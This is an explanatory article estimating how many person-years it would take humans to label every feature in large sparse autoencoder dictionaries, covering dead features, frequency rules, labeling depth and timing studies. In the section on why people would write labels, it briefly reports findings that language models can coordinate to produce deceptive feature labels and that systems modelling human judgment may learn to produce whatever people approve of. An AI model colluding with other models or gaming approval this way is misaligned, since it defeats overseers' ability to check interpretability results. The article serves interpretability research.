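# How much human labor it would take to label every feature in a dictionary of millions

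## Dictionary features and what a human label says about them

A large language model turns text into lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer to predict the next word. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what those numbers represent. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that researchers train to rebuild the model's internal activity using only a few active units from a very large set. Each unit is called a feature, and the full set that one sparse autoencoder learns at one place in a model is called a dictionary. The largest dictionaries published in 2024 hold tens of millions of features.

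Training gives each feature a number but no name. A person or a program has to look at the texts that activate the feature and write down in a few words what it responds to. Those words are the feature's label, which papers also call an explanation, a description or an interpretation.

### Why single neurons are poor units

Many of the neurons that make up a network are hard to label because they respond to several unrelated things. Each neuron has an activation, a number that gives the strength of its response at a given point in a text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), a study of a very small language model at the AI company Anthropic, describes one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An older image-recognition network has a neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such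 neurons polysemantic. An accurate label for one would have to list everything it responds to, and someone who saw a high activation would still not know which item on the list was present.

The leading explanation is superposition. A model benefits from representing more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept gets its own combination of neurons, and the combinations overlap. The overlap does limited harm because most concepts are absent from most texts.

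Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which superposition could not occur, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a toy case. In it, text comes in four equally common types, each with its own correct next word, and the model has a single on/off neuron. If the neuron fires for one type only, the model gets that type right and guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two types, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favors the neuron that fires for two unrelated types of text.

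### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions in the model's activity instead of neurons. At each token (a word or a piece of one), the activity at the chosen place in the model is a list of numbers, the activation vector **x**. The autoencoder approximates it as a sum:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **d**ᵢ is the fixed direction of feature *i*, *f*ᵢ(**x**) is the feature's activation at this token, and **b** is a constant offset. The first half of the network, the encoder, computes each activation by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in **x**, adding a constant, and setting any negative result to zero. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds the results and **b**. Training reduces both the gap between the rebuilt vector and the original and the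 total amount of feature activation. Penalizing total activation makes the result sparse, because the penalty is lower when a few features account for a vector than when many do.

The main dictionary in the 2023 study decomposed the activations of 512 neurons into 4,096 features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at any one token, even in a dictionary of millions. For 82% of the features they sampled, no neuron in the earlier layers correlated with the feature above 0.3, so the autoencoder had not simply rediscovered neurons. They also inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random features by hand and found the neurons markedly harder to interpret.

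The decomposition accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity at that layer, so even a perfect label on every feature could leave up to 35% undescribed. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses "feature" in a stricter sense, for a structure that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on its expression. In that sense, a unit of a sparse autoencoder is only a candidate feature until someone tests it. The survey adds that a network may use concepts for which people have no words, so a labeler may spend time on features that match nothing a person would recognize.

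Some features have no activating examples for a labeler to read. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it did not activate once over a sample of ten million tokens at the end of training. Only the remaining features need a label. Which features count as dead depends on the sample, because a feature for a very rare concept could be inactive for ten million tokens and activate in the next ten million.

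### What a labeler sees

The labeler starts with the texts that activate the feature most strongly. Templeton and colleagues showed examples from the top 20 for each feature, with every token colored by activation strength. The excerpts can be very short. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined stored examples from Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each feature of many dictionaries. The examples were for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and were windows of 17 tokens cut around the strongest activation. The labeler tries to guess what such fragments have in common.

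The words that activate a feature may be related by meaning or by spelling. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature for mathematics, which fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and another for typing errors, which fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve". A labeler who looks only for topics will miss the typing errors.

A label that fits a feature's strongest activations often fits its weaker ones less well. One feature in the small 2023 model responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises to 98% above an activation of 5 and falls to 25% where the feature is barely active. Someone who read only the top texts would write "Arabic script" and would be wrong about most of the faintest activations. Templeton and colleagues saw the same pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet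 and could not settle on one cause. The model may use weak activations for loosely related ideas or for low confidence, the autoencoder may have separated its features badly, or the label may be slightly off. They expect very weak activations to matter little, because the strongest ones have the most effect on the model's behavior.

The labeler can also look at the output words that the feature promotes or suppresses. Software finds these words by carrying the feature's direction through to the model's output and ranking the vocabulary by the result. The words may support a label only in part. A Neuronpedia page for one GPT-2 small feature shows two labels, both written by language models, and one of them is "references to players in a game context". The top promoted word is "players" and the fifth is "Players", but the three between them are "hip", "beware" and "testing". The page also lists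 the feature's density, the share of tokens on which it fires, as 0.034%, or about one in 2,900.

A code feature in Claude 3 Sonnet shows how much a first impression can mislead. Templeton and colleagues noticed it firing on a Python variable misspelled "rihgt". To check whether the feature was specific to Python, they tried the same typo in C and Scheme, and it fired there too. It did not fire when they put the typo into ordinary English, but it did fire on code with no typo that divided by zero. They settled on the label "errors in code", which none of the first examples would have suggested by itself. Each test required text written for the purpose, so a person who labels from a fixed page of excerpts could not run these tests.

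### The two claims in a label

The best-known feature from the Claude 3 Sonnet study is labeled "Golden Gate Bridge". Anyone who gives it that label claims that the bridge is present in the text when the feature fires, which Templeton and colleagues call specificity. The labeler also claims that changing the feature changes the model's behavior in a way that fits the label.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" tested the specificity of its Golden Gate Bridge feature on about 1,000 activations. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model from the same company as the one studied, graded each activation from 0, where the concept is unrelated to the text, to 3, where it clearly matches the text. The strongest activations were essentially all references to the bridge. Weaker ones included other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments.

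To test the second claim, the researchers held the feature at ten times its maximum activation while the model answered a user. The model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This result adds evidence beyond the first test because the label came from texts in which the feature was active, while the researchers intervened where it was not.

Evidence about what activates a feature does not show that the model uses it. A sparse autoencoder learns from the model's activations alone, and Bricken and colleagues point out that a feature could in theory capture a pattern in the training text that plays no part in what the model does. Barez and colleagues say that one of the field's standard mistakes is to treat a coherent interpretation of a feature as proof that the model uses it. Some recent work therefore splits the label into parts. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a system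 that writes separate interpretations of what activates the feature, its effect on the output, and its function. A label can rest on only the texts that activate the feature most strongly, on further tests with new texts and texts that activate it more weakly, or on interventions as well. The labor required differs a good deal between these options.

The label also doesn't establish that the feature fires whenever the bridge comes up. That property, called sensitivity, is harder to measure. Templeton and colleagues had trouble generating an unbiased set of texts about a concept, so they settled for a basic check, in which the feature fired strongly on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. A feature can miss instances of the concept it is labeled with. In a random set of examples, the Arabic-script feature missed the Arabic definite article five times,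 and each time a different Arabic-script feature fired instead. Anyone who wants to use a label to detect a concept, rather than just to interpret a feature, would have to test for such gaps.

### Why people would write the labels

Researchers mostly use language models to label features because the models work quickly and cheaply. The main argument for using people is that when one language model writes a label, it is usually another model that scores it, and Kim and colleagues observe that there is no independent correct answer to compare the label with. Different models can write contradictory labels for the same feature, and different scoring methods can give conflicting results for the same label. Kim and colleagues also cite findings that language models can coordinate to produce deceptive labels, which would make a second model a poor check on the first.

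Chen's study gives a reason to treat high scores on a common test of labels, called fuzzing, as weak evidence that the labels are good. In this test, a language model reads a label and some excerpts with certain tokens marked, and answers whether the marked tokens fit the label. Chen scored the same excerpts with a rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. The rule works because the software centers each activating excerpt on the token where the feature is most active, and marks that token. Over 500 random features, the rule reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on activating and on non-activating excerpts) of 0.979, against 0.838 for the language models. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen had to rebuild them. When Chen placed the marks in the non-activating excerpts at random, the rule fell to 0.880 and its lead was no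 longer statistically clear. Chen also found no sign that the language models had taken the shortcut, so the labels may well be fine.

Human labelers share some of these problems. In *C²R* (2026), a study of a modified sparse autoencoder, human annotators received the same activating and unseen excerpts as the language models. This is the right design for a comparison, but any flaw in the excerpts can mislead the people too. People also have no known correct label to check theirs against. However, their mistakes probably have different causes than the model's, so a human label has some value in a safety check even if it is no more accurate.

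A more speculative reason comes from proposals to build AI that knows little about people. Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), argue that when a system models human judgment, human approval of its output becomes weaker evidence that the output is good, because the system may have learned to produce whatever people approve of. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes STEM AI, a model trained purely on abstract science, engineering and mathematics problems. One could imagine using such a system to extract features from another model, since that is a numerical task. It would lack the human concepts to name many of them, such as sarcasm or flattery, so people would have to label every feature that matters, without machine labels as a fallback. Neither text proposes this division of labor, and Hubinger says that STEM AI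 could not do alignment work. Kumar and Garrabrant also concede that even abstract tasks carry some information about the people who set them.

Kim and colleagues call manual inspection infeasible even for dictionaries far smaller than the largest. Whether they are right about exhaustive labeling, in which every alive feature gets a label, depends on whether volunteers or paid crowds could supply the person-hours it requires. That total is the product of four quantities: the number of alive features, the time one person needs to label a feature, the number of people who must independently label or check each feature, and the number of times the work must start over because the model or dictionary has changed.

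## Counting the features that need a label

The number of alive features is the easiest of the four quantities to determine, because a program can count them. People usually quote the dictionary's total size instead, which includes features that never came into use.

### From total size to alive features

Researchers choose the size of a dictionary before they train it, and training leaves some features dead. The number of labels needed is the dictionary's size multiplied by the share of features that are alive.

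Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries of different sizes on the activity halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one at OpenAI on the activity five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. Both groups used the ten-million-token test for dead features. The figures in the last column of the table are calculated and rounded.

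| Dictionary (2024) | Total features | Dead | Alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, smallest | 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, middle | 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, largest | 33,554,432 | about 65% | 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

The GPT-4 dictionary is half the size of the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet, but it has more features to label. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary has eight times as many features in total as the middle one, but only about four times as many alive features.

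The difference in dead shares comes largely from how the two groups trained their dictionaries. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features could die if they did nothing to prevent it, so they made two changes. They started the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each feature at first responded to the same direction it adds to the rebuilt vector. They also added a second training objective that used dead features to reconstruct the error left by the active ones, which gave dead features a way to become active again.

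The share of dead features therefore depends on more than the model and the dictionary's size, so the 65% can't be assumed to hold for a new project. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the share, which can more than double the labor. If their largest dictionary had lost only 7% of its features, it would have had about 31 million to label instead of 12 million.

The test can also count a rare feature as dead. If activations occur at random, a feature that fires on average once in 12 million tokens has a 43% chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million. This matters little for the GPT-4 dictionary, where the test counted only about 1 million features as dead. In the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary it counted about 22 million, and if a tenth of those were rare instead, the workload would grow by about 2 million labels.

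All four dictionaries describe a single layer of a single model. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer because they expected to find interesting, abstract features there. Labeling the whole model would require repeating the count at every other layer. With 12 million alive features at each of 60 layers, for example, the total would be 720 million. Many of those features would duplicate one another, because much of what a model represents at one layer is still there at the next.

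### How rare a concept can be and still get a feature

The figures of 12 million and 15 million come from particular training runs. A complete dictionary, with a feature for every concept the model represents, could be much larger. The best evidence on how much larger comes from a test by Templeton and colleagues, who compared how often a concept appears in text with whether it has its own feature.

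They took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose both common and rare concepts, all with unambiguous one-word names. To estimate how often each concept occurs, they counted appearances of its name, with a space on either side, in a close substitute for the autoencoder's training text. The search was imperfect because it also counted uses of "lead" unrelated to the metal.

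They then looked for a matching feature by giving the model a short prompt that ended with the concept and taking the five features most active on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote a label for each of the five, and a human rater judged whether any label singled out the concept. The standard was fairly strict. For the physicist Richard Feynman, a label about mid-century physicists with him as one example did not count, while one with the phrase "especially Richard Feynman" barely passed.

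Common concepts almost always had a feature and very rare ones did not. For each dictionary there was a frequency at which a concept became more likely than not to have one, and that frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of alive features:

$$f_{50} \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{alive}}}$$

With 12 million alive features, a concept that appears once in 12 million tokens has about an even chance of having a feature in the dictionary. In the smallest dictionary, with about 1 million alive features, a concept needs to appear about once in a million tokens to have the same chance. The chance rises gradually with frequency, so a dictionary will include some concepts rarer than this and miss some that are more common. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive features, the curves of chance against frequency nearly coincided for the three dictionaries.

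By the same relation, a dictionary needs about 1/*f* alive features to have an even chance of containing one for a concept of frequency *f*. For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, that is about a billion alive features.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, give a simple explanation of why frequency should matter so much. They treat training as the allocation of a limited number of features. Suppose a concept is either present or absent, and occurs in a share *p* of the data. Without a feature for it, the autoencoder incurs a penalty of 1 each time the concept occurs. With a feature, it incurs only the smaller sparsity penalty λ. The feature therefore reduces the average penalty by *p*(1 − λ). This reduction is largest for the most common concepts, so an autoencoder with *N* features does best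 by covering the *N* most common ones.

Templeton and colleagues speculate that the rest of the pattern comes from Zipf's law, the observation that in many collections the *n*th most common item is about 1/*n* as frequent as the most common one. If concepts follow this law, the last concept to get a feature in a dictionary of *N* features will have a frequency proportional to 1/*N*.

The estimate of a billion features is still a long extrapolation, about 85 times the size of the largest dictionary in the test. The test also covered only concrete things with one-word names, and nobody can count how often something like sarcasm occurs by searching for the word. The true number could also be higher than a billion. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear 10,000 times in ten trillion tokens of training data, and a model trained on that much text might well have learned much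 rarer concepts.

Rare features in a dictionary of that size would also be hard to count and label. A feature that fires once in a billion tokens has about a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of ten million, so nearly all such features would count as dead under the usual test. Software would have to search about 20 billion tokens to collect 20 examples of one such feature for a labeler to read.

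Training a billion-feature dictionary would take far more computing than training OpenAI's 16-million-feature autoencoder, which used 40 billion tokens. Templeton and colleagues reason that if an autoencoder must see a concept some fixed number of times to learn it, the training text has to grow in proportion to the number of features. A billion features would then need 2.5 trillion tokens. Gao and colleagues measured slower growth on GPT-4's activity, roughly as the number of features to the power 0.65, which would give about 600 billion tokens, but they note that this trend must break at some point. Computing rises with the number of features multiplied by the amount of text, so multiplying the two increases gives a run roughly 900 to 3,900 times as large as OpenAI's. The billion-feature workload is a planning case, since someone would first have to build the dictionary.

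### What the largest dictionaries miss

Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. Templeton and colleagues looked for a feature for each of the 32 boroughs in their largest dictionary and found one for only about 60%, so about 13 were missing. The dictionary therefore left out things the model represents.

The search may have missed some features that exist. It covered only the five most active features for each borough and relied on a language model to label them, so a borough feature with a vague label would have counted as absent. This probably doesn't explain all 13 absences, because coverage rose steadily with dictionary size, as expected if the smaller dictionaries lacked the features.

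Templeton and colleagues think it quite likely that they are orders of magnitude short of all the features in the model, even at the one layer they studied. They have no estimate of the total and do not know how they would recognize a complete set, or whether "all the features" is the right way to think about it. "Orders of magnitude" implies at least two, and two above 12 million is 1.2 billion, so the once-in-a-billion case is close to the smallest total their phrase allows. Google DeepMind (2024) is similarly loose, saying that a language model can likely detect "millions or even billions" of features. These are informed guesses, and neither group derived its figure from a count.

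Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activity at one layer with a reconstruction from their 16-million-feature dictionary, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Its performance fell to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute, so the dictionary had evidently lost a good deal that GPT-4 uses. We can't convert this loss into a number of missing features, because some of it may come from noise or from structure that no list of separate features would capture. The same study found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same accuracy, so a dictionary of this size would probably leave a wider gap for a larger model.

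### Why fewer labels might be enough

A dictionary can represent a concept that has no feature of its own by combining other features. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which could be identified by one feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State. A London borough without its own feature might likewise be represented by a combination of features for London, local government and a particular part of the city.

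This makes a billion features seem less necessary. Twelve million features can combine in far more than 12 million ways, just as an ordinary vocabulary can describe things that have no word of their own. But whoever uses the labels then has to notice which features are active together and work out what the combination means. Someone searching the labels for one rare and dangerous topic would not find it if it had no feature of its own. A separate feature is worth having for that purpose, and the frequency rule gives how large the dictionary would have to be to include it.

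A second possibility is that many features represent parts of the same continuous quantity rather than separate concepts. A model may store such a quantity, for example the time of day, as a position on a curve. A sparse autoencoder can then cover the curve with features that each respond to one short stretch. Michaud and colleagues call this tiling and show it with points on a circle, which autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 features divided into progressively shorter arcs.

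Tiling becomes a problem for the count when finer division of one common quantity reduces the error more than a new feature for a rare concept would. In their mathematical model, the frequency of the *i*th most common concept falls as *i* to the power −(1 + α), and the error on a concept falls as the number of features spent on it to the power −β. If α is smaller than β, the number of distinct concepts that the dictionary finds grows in proportion to its size *N*. If β is smaller than α, the number of distinct concepts *D* grows more slowly:

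$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

In one simulation, many features could tile a single common quantity, while every other concept was either present or absent. A dictionary with 100 million features represented only 3 million distinct concepts, because nearly all the other features tiled that one quantity.

That much tiling would make labeling much easier than one would expect from the feature count. About 97 million features would need the same label with a different position on a scale, and software could fill in the position once a person had recognized the pattern. Tiling would also make rare concepts harder to capture, since even a billion features might not include concepts that appear once in a billion tokens.

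Michaud and colleagues do not settle whether real dictionaries behave this way. Their strongest evidence that they don't is that tiling stopped early when the signal's strength was allowed to vary, as it seems to in real models. The autoencoder then used about two features for each dimension of the quantity and gained nothing from more. They also looked for crowded features in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 features pointed in almost the same direction as their nearest neighbor. When they examined these features in one dictionary of about 262,000, every neighbor was dead, with no activations over 250 million tokens. An older image-recognition network had many more near-identical pairs, but these may just be duplicates.

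The frequency test on Claude 3 Sonnet also suggests that tiling did not absorb most of the new features. The three curves stayed close together over a twelvefold range. They would have separated if the larger dictionaries had reached fewer rare concepts than their alive counts implied. Some tiling may still occur, but there is no good basis for subtracting it from the number of labels before examining the dictionary in question. Larger dictionaries also split broad features into narrower ones, which adds labels without adding new subjects.

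### Dictionaries published in 2025 and 2026

The later releases mostly spread their features over many layers of a model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features across all the model's layers. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes this relative of the sparse autoencoder, which stands in for the parts of the model that contain the neurons. Its features reproduce what those parts compute, whereas an autoencoder's features only rebuild the activity at one place.

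Labeling these features would be the same task, since people also interpret them from the texts that activate them. If the share of dead features fell between those of the two largest 2024 dictionaries, 7% and 65%, between 10 million and 28 million of these features would be alive (arithmetic). Labeling them would take about as much work as labeling one of the 2024 dictionaries, but would cover a whole model. That coverage is limited, however, as Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account of the model's behavior for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

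Google's open release is much larger in total but contains no single dictionary of comparable size. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries for five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Every layer has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 features at three places, and four layers in each model also have one of about a million. On *gemma scope 2 4b it*, a download page for one of the models, Google generally recommends the dictionaries with 64,000 or 256,000 features.

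A labeling project would pick one dictionary for each place in the model rather than add up every dictionary in this release, because many of them describe the same activity at a different size or level of sparsity. For the 27-billion-parameter model, which has 62 layers, one dictionary of 256,000 features at each of the three places in every layer comes to about 49 million features, dead ones included (arithmetic). With only one place per layer, the total is 16 million. Features also overlap between layers. When McDougall and colleagues combined features from several layers, they kept selecting features for more or less the same concept and had to write a procedure to skip the repeats.

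Alibaba's Qwen team published a similar set, *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which covers several models in the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families and has a separate dictionary for each layer. The blog post *qwen ai releases qwen scope open source* (2026) puts the number of models at seven and the widest dictionaries at about 128,000 features. For Qwen3.5-27B, a command reproduced in BestHub's *Alibaba’s Qwen‑Scope* specifies 64 layers with 81,920 features each, which multiplies to 5.2 million. These figures come from secondary sites, so a planner should confirm them against the files.

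No single dictionary in these releases is larger than the 2024 dictionary of 34 million features, which is the largest described here. It may not be the largest ever built, since these releases cover fairly small models and a laboratory may have built a larger dictionary for one of the frontier models of 2026. An estimate for labeling a newer model should start from a newer count if one exists, and that count will probably be higher if the model is bigger.

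### Three workloads

The labor estimates use three cases, each covering one layer. The two smaller cases are based on existing dictionaries and the measured share of dead features in them. The largest is based on the frequency rule and represents a dictionary that gives a concept its own feature even if the concept appears only once in a billion tokens. The last column shows the calculated labor needed to spend one minute on every feature, assuming one person per feature and 2,000 hours in a person-year.

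| Alive features | Basis | Main uncertainty | Person-years for each minute per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | Largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, from Templeton and colleagues | Some of the 22 million features counted as dead may be rare | 100 |
| 15 million | GPT-4 dictionary, from Gao and colleagues | Small, since only 7% are dead | 125 |
| 1 billion | Frequency rule, applied to once-in-a-billion concepts | Extrapolation of about 85 times; combinations of features may make it unnecessary | 8,300 |

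## How long one person takes to label one feature

How long a feature takes to label depends mostly on how thoroughly the person checks the label. One person may write "DNA sequences" after only seeing DNA in the feature's strongest examples, while another could spend an hour looking for counterexamples and experimenting on the model before writing the same words.

### Three depths of label

To write a quick label, a person reads the texts that activate the feature most strongly, typically about 20, and describes what they have in common in a few words. The labeler has not looked at weaker activations, so the label is only reliable for the strongest ones.

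To write a tested label, the labeler looks for texts that the quick label gets wrong. Some come from the feature's weaker activations. Others are new texts, some that fit the label, where the feature should fire, and some that nearly fit, where it should not. When the feature does something the label doesn't predict, the labeler rewrites the label and tests it again. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two researchers did much of this reading, though a tested label also requires new texts. For each of 30 random alive features per autoencoder, they looked at the top 20 texts, a random sample of weaker ones, and the output words that the feature promotes.

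To write a functional label, the labeler also finds out how the feature affects the model's output. The list of words the feature promotes is a useful first clue, but it may only partly support a label.

The list of words a feature promotes takes seconds to read, but Bricken and colleagues give three reasons why it can overstate what the feature does. The effect may be too small to matter at the feature's usual activations, other features may make the promoted words very unlikely whenever this one is active, and the list is calculated by an approximation. The labeler therefore has to compare the model's output at the feature's normal value with its output when the feature is set to zero or held at a high value.

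### One feature at each depth

Feature 2937 in the main dictionary of the 2023 study is a convenient example because Bricken and colleagues published evidence for all three depths. The text that activates it most strongly consists of long runs of the capital letters A, C, G and T. All ten random examples with an activation above 6 are DNA sequences. A labeler who knows the letters for the four DNA bases could write a reasonable quick label, "strings of A, C, G and T", in well under a minute.

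To test this idea, Bricken and colleagues wrote a program that estimates how likely a piece of text is to be a random string of those four letters. They looked for mismatches between the program's results and the feature's, at several levels of activation. The feature fired on "TGG AGT", which the program had rejected because of the space. It also fired on the punctuation in "5'-TCT", a way of writing one end of a DNA strand. In all but two of the mismatches where the feature fired, the text was DNA in a format the program didn't allow for.

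They also found a DNA sequence on which the program fired but the feature did not, though the feature began firing at the next token. A better label would be "DNA sequences and the notation around them, usually after the first few letters". A careful labeler would also try "CAT" in a sentence about a pet, since those letters occur in both DNA and ordinary text.

The tokens this feature promotes most are combinations of bases such as AGT and GCC. When the researchers set the feature to zero, the model became worse at predicting the sequence that followed. This helps explain the punctuation in "5'-TCT", which isn't DNA but is a good sign that DNA comes next. The functional label could therefore add "makes the letters of DNA bases more likely as the next token".

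Few features are as easy to test as the DNA feature. Bricken and colleagues picked it partly because a short program can recognize DNA, and they note that they could not easily write such a program for a feature about fantasy games. For most features, a person would have to read each test text and decide whether it fits the label.

### What researchers have timed

No published study appears to have timed people writing labels for a language model's features from scratch. The closest is by Kim and colleagues, who timed three interpretability researchers as they judged machine labels. The features came from a 16,384-feature dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, the researchers could see three machine labels with their scores and 20 activating texts, five from each quarter of the activation range.

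In the first of three stages, the researchers compared pairs of similar features and decided whether each pair split one concept arbitrarily. In the second, they judged whether the machine labels matched a feature's texts. In the third, they took features with poor labels and decided whether each feature had a pattern in spelling or form that the label left out, a pattern in context that it left out, or no pattern.

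| Judgment | Number made | Seconds each, by researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Do two similar features split one concept? | 197 pairs | 28 to 50 |
| Do the labels match the texts? | 129 features | 45 to 56 |
| What did the labels miss? | 147 features | 50 to 65 |

Many features needed more than one judgment. The three researchers spent 371 minutes in total and reached 279 final diagnoses, which works out to about 1.3 minutes each. One of the study's authors later judged 233 of the features again, with more time and a language model's written reasons to consult. That took about eight hours, or roughly two minutes per feature.

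Writing a label would probably take longer than these times, because the researchers were given three suggested labels and only had to choose a category. But they also read weaker activations and diagnosed why labels failed, which someone writing a quick label wouldn't need to do. Each worked for only about two hours, so the study doesn't show what pace someone could keep up for a year.

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) timed a task closer to writing and testing a label, though for an image model. They gave 21 people two features from a sparse autoencoder. For each feature, participants looked at five images that activated it strongly, wrote down the concept, and then predicted how strongly the feature would respond to each of the 16 parts of ten more images. That required 160 predictions per feature.

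Participants took 25 minutes on average to label two features, which works out to 12.5 minutes each, so the researchers limited the study to two. Both features had simple subjects, tree branches and bodies of water. Even so, the researchers discarded the answers of five participants, some of whom wrote things like "I don't know". An experienced labeler would be faster, because the 25 minutes included getting used to an unfamiliar task. Labeling text features would probably take longer, though, since people take in a picture faster than a paragraph.

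### What pay implies about time

Two studies of image models report what they paid crowd workers to check labels. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, earned $0.08 per response. They looked at ten images that strongly activated a neuron, rated how well each suggested label fitted them, and picked the best label.

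Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) paid workers $0.06 per task in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. In each task, a worker saw one label and 15 images and selected the images that matched the label. They used 90 images per label and two workers per image, so checking one label cost $0.72.

Converting these payments into time requires an assumed wage. At $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum, $0.08 pays for 40 seconds and $0.06 for 30 seconds. At $15 an hour, the times fall to 19 and 14 seconds. At these wages, one worker's share of the second test, all 90 images, would take between 1.4 and 3 minutes. These estimates reflect how much time the researchers expected to pay for, and workers may have taken longer.

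The second study also shows why testing a label requires well-chosen texts. Most concepts are rare, so a small random sample of images often contains no example of a given concept. Having three people check the whole collection would have cost Oikarinen and colleagues about $600 per label, so they used a second model to select images likely to be informative. This gave similar accuracy with about a thirtieth as many images as random selection needed. A labeling project would likewise need software to find promising test texts, or its labelers would spend most of their time on uninformative ones.

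Kim and colleagues paid their researchers $70 an hour. Each session lasted three hours, including a tutorial, interviews and breaks, so the three sessions cost $630, which works out to about $2.26 per final diagnosis. The hourly rate accounts for most of the difference from the crowd payments.

### Rating a feature and writing its label

Before 2025, people mostly labeled features to compare kinds of sparse autoencoder, so they needed only a small sample. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), five people rated 150 features of one model and seven people rated 192 of another. For each feature, they looked for an explanation of its behavior, especially its strongest activations, and wrote down any they found. They then answered yes, maybe or no to whether the feature was interpretable. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) describes a similar study in which each rater judged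 81 features, one from each of 81 autoencoders, and gave a short explanation where possible.

This is close to writing quick labels, and it shows that one person can get through several dozen features for a study. At two minutes each, 81 features would take just under three hours.

Crowd workers in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) also wrote a description of each feature and rated its interpretability and complexity from 0 to 100. Random features averaged 52.8 for interpretability. Features from two circuits, groups of features that work together to produce one behavior, averaged 62.3 and 81.5. This matters for estimating time because a study of features that someone has already found interesting will tend to include easier ones, while exhaustive labeling must also cover the random ones.

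Rating is quicker than labeling when the labeler only has to say whether a finished label fits, but a good rating of a feature's interpretability can take longer than a quick label. In the 2023 study, one researcher scored features and neurons without knowing which was which. He first formed an interpretation from the promoted words and from activations of every strength. He then gave up to 14 points in total for his confidence in the interpretation, how well the activating tokens and the promoted words fitted it, and how specific it was.

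He scored each range of activation separately, so that a feature could not do well on its strongest examples alone. He scored 412 ranges across 162 features and neurons. Bricken and colleagues say the sample was small because the method is labor intensive. The median score was 12 for the features and 0 for the neurons, meaning he could not even form a guess about the typical neuron.

Newer studies have also asked people to judge or predict more than the strongest activations. In *C²R*, three annotators labeled 30 features and then predicted whether each feature would activate on particular excerpts. Each annotator made 450 predictions, or 15 per feature if the predictions were divided evenly. In *From Input to Output*, two researchers rated the plausibility of functional labels for 40 features. This was much less work than producing the labels by hand, because the system had already run the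 experiments and written the labels.

### What makes a feature slow to label

Labeling some features takes knowledge that the labeler may not have. The Arabic-script feature in the 2023 study promotes "\xd8" and "\xd9", which stand for the first half of many Arabic characters. A labeler may be able to read Arabic but not recognize these codes, or the reverse. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that crowd workers may favor simple labels over accurate ones that need expert knowledge, and suggest hiring experts for specialized subjects. A large dictionary will have features for many languages and technical fields, so a project would have to send each feature to someone who can understand it, or allow time for labelers to look things up.

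Features that respond to the form of words can be hard to label for a different reason. One researcher in the study by Kim and colleagues said such patterns were easier to overlook than patterns of meaning. Another compared a feature that fired on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", with one that fired only on "state". The first seemed to cover every "sta" word except "state". Someone labeling either feature alone would have no reason to suspect this exception and would need to look at a second feature's page to find it.

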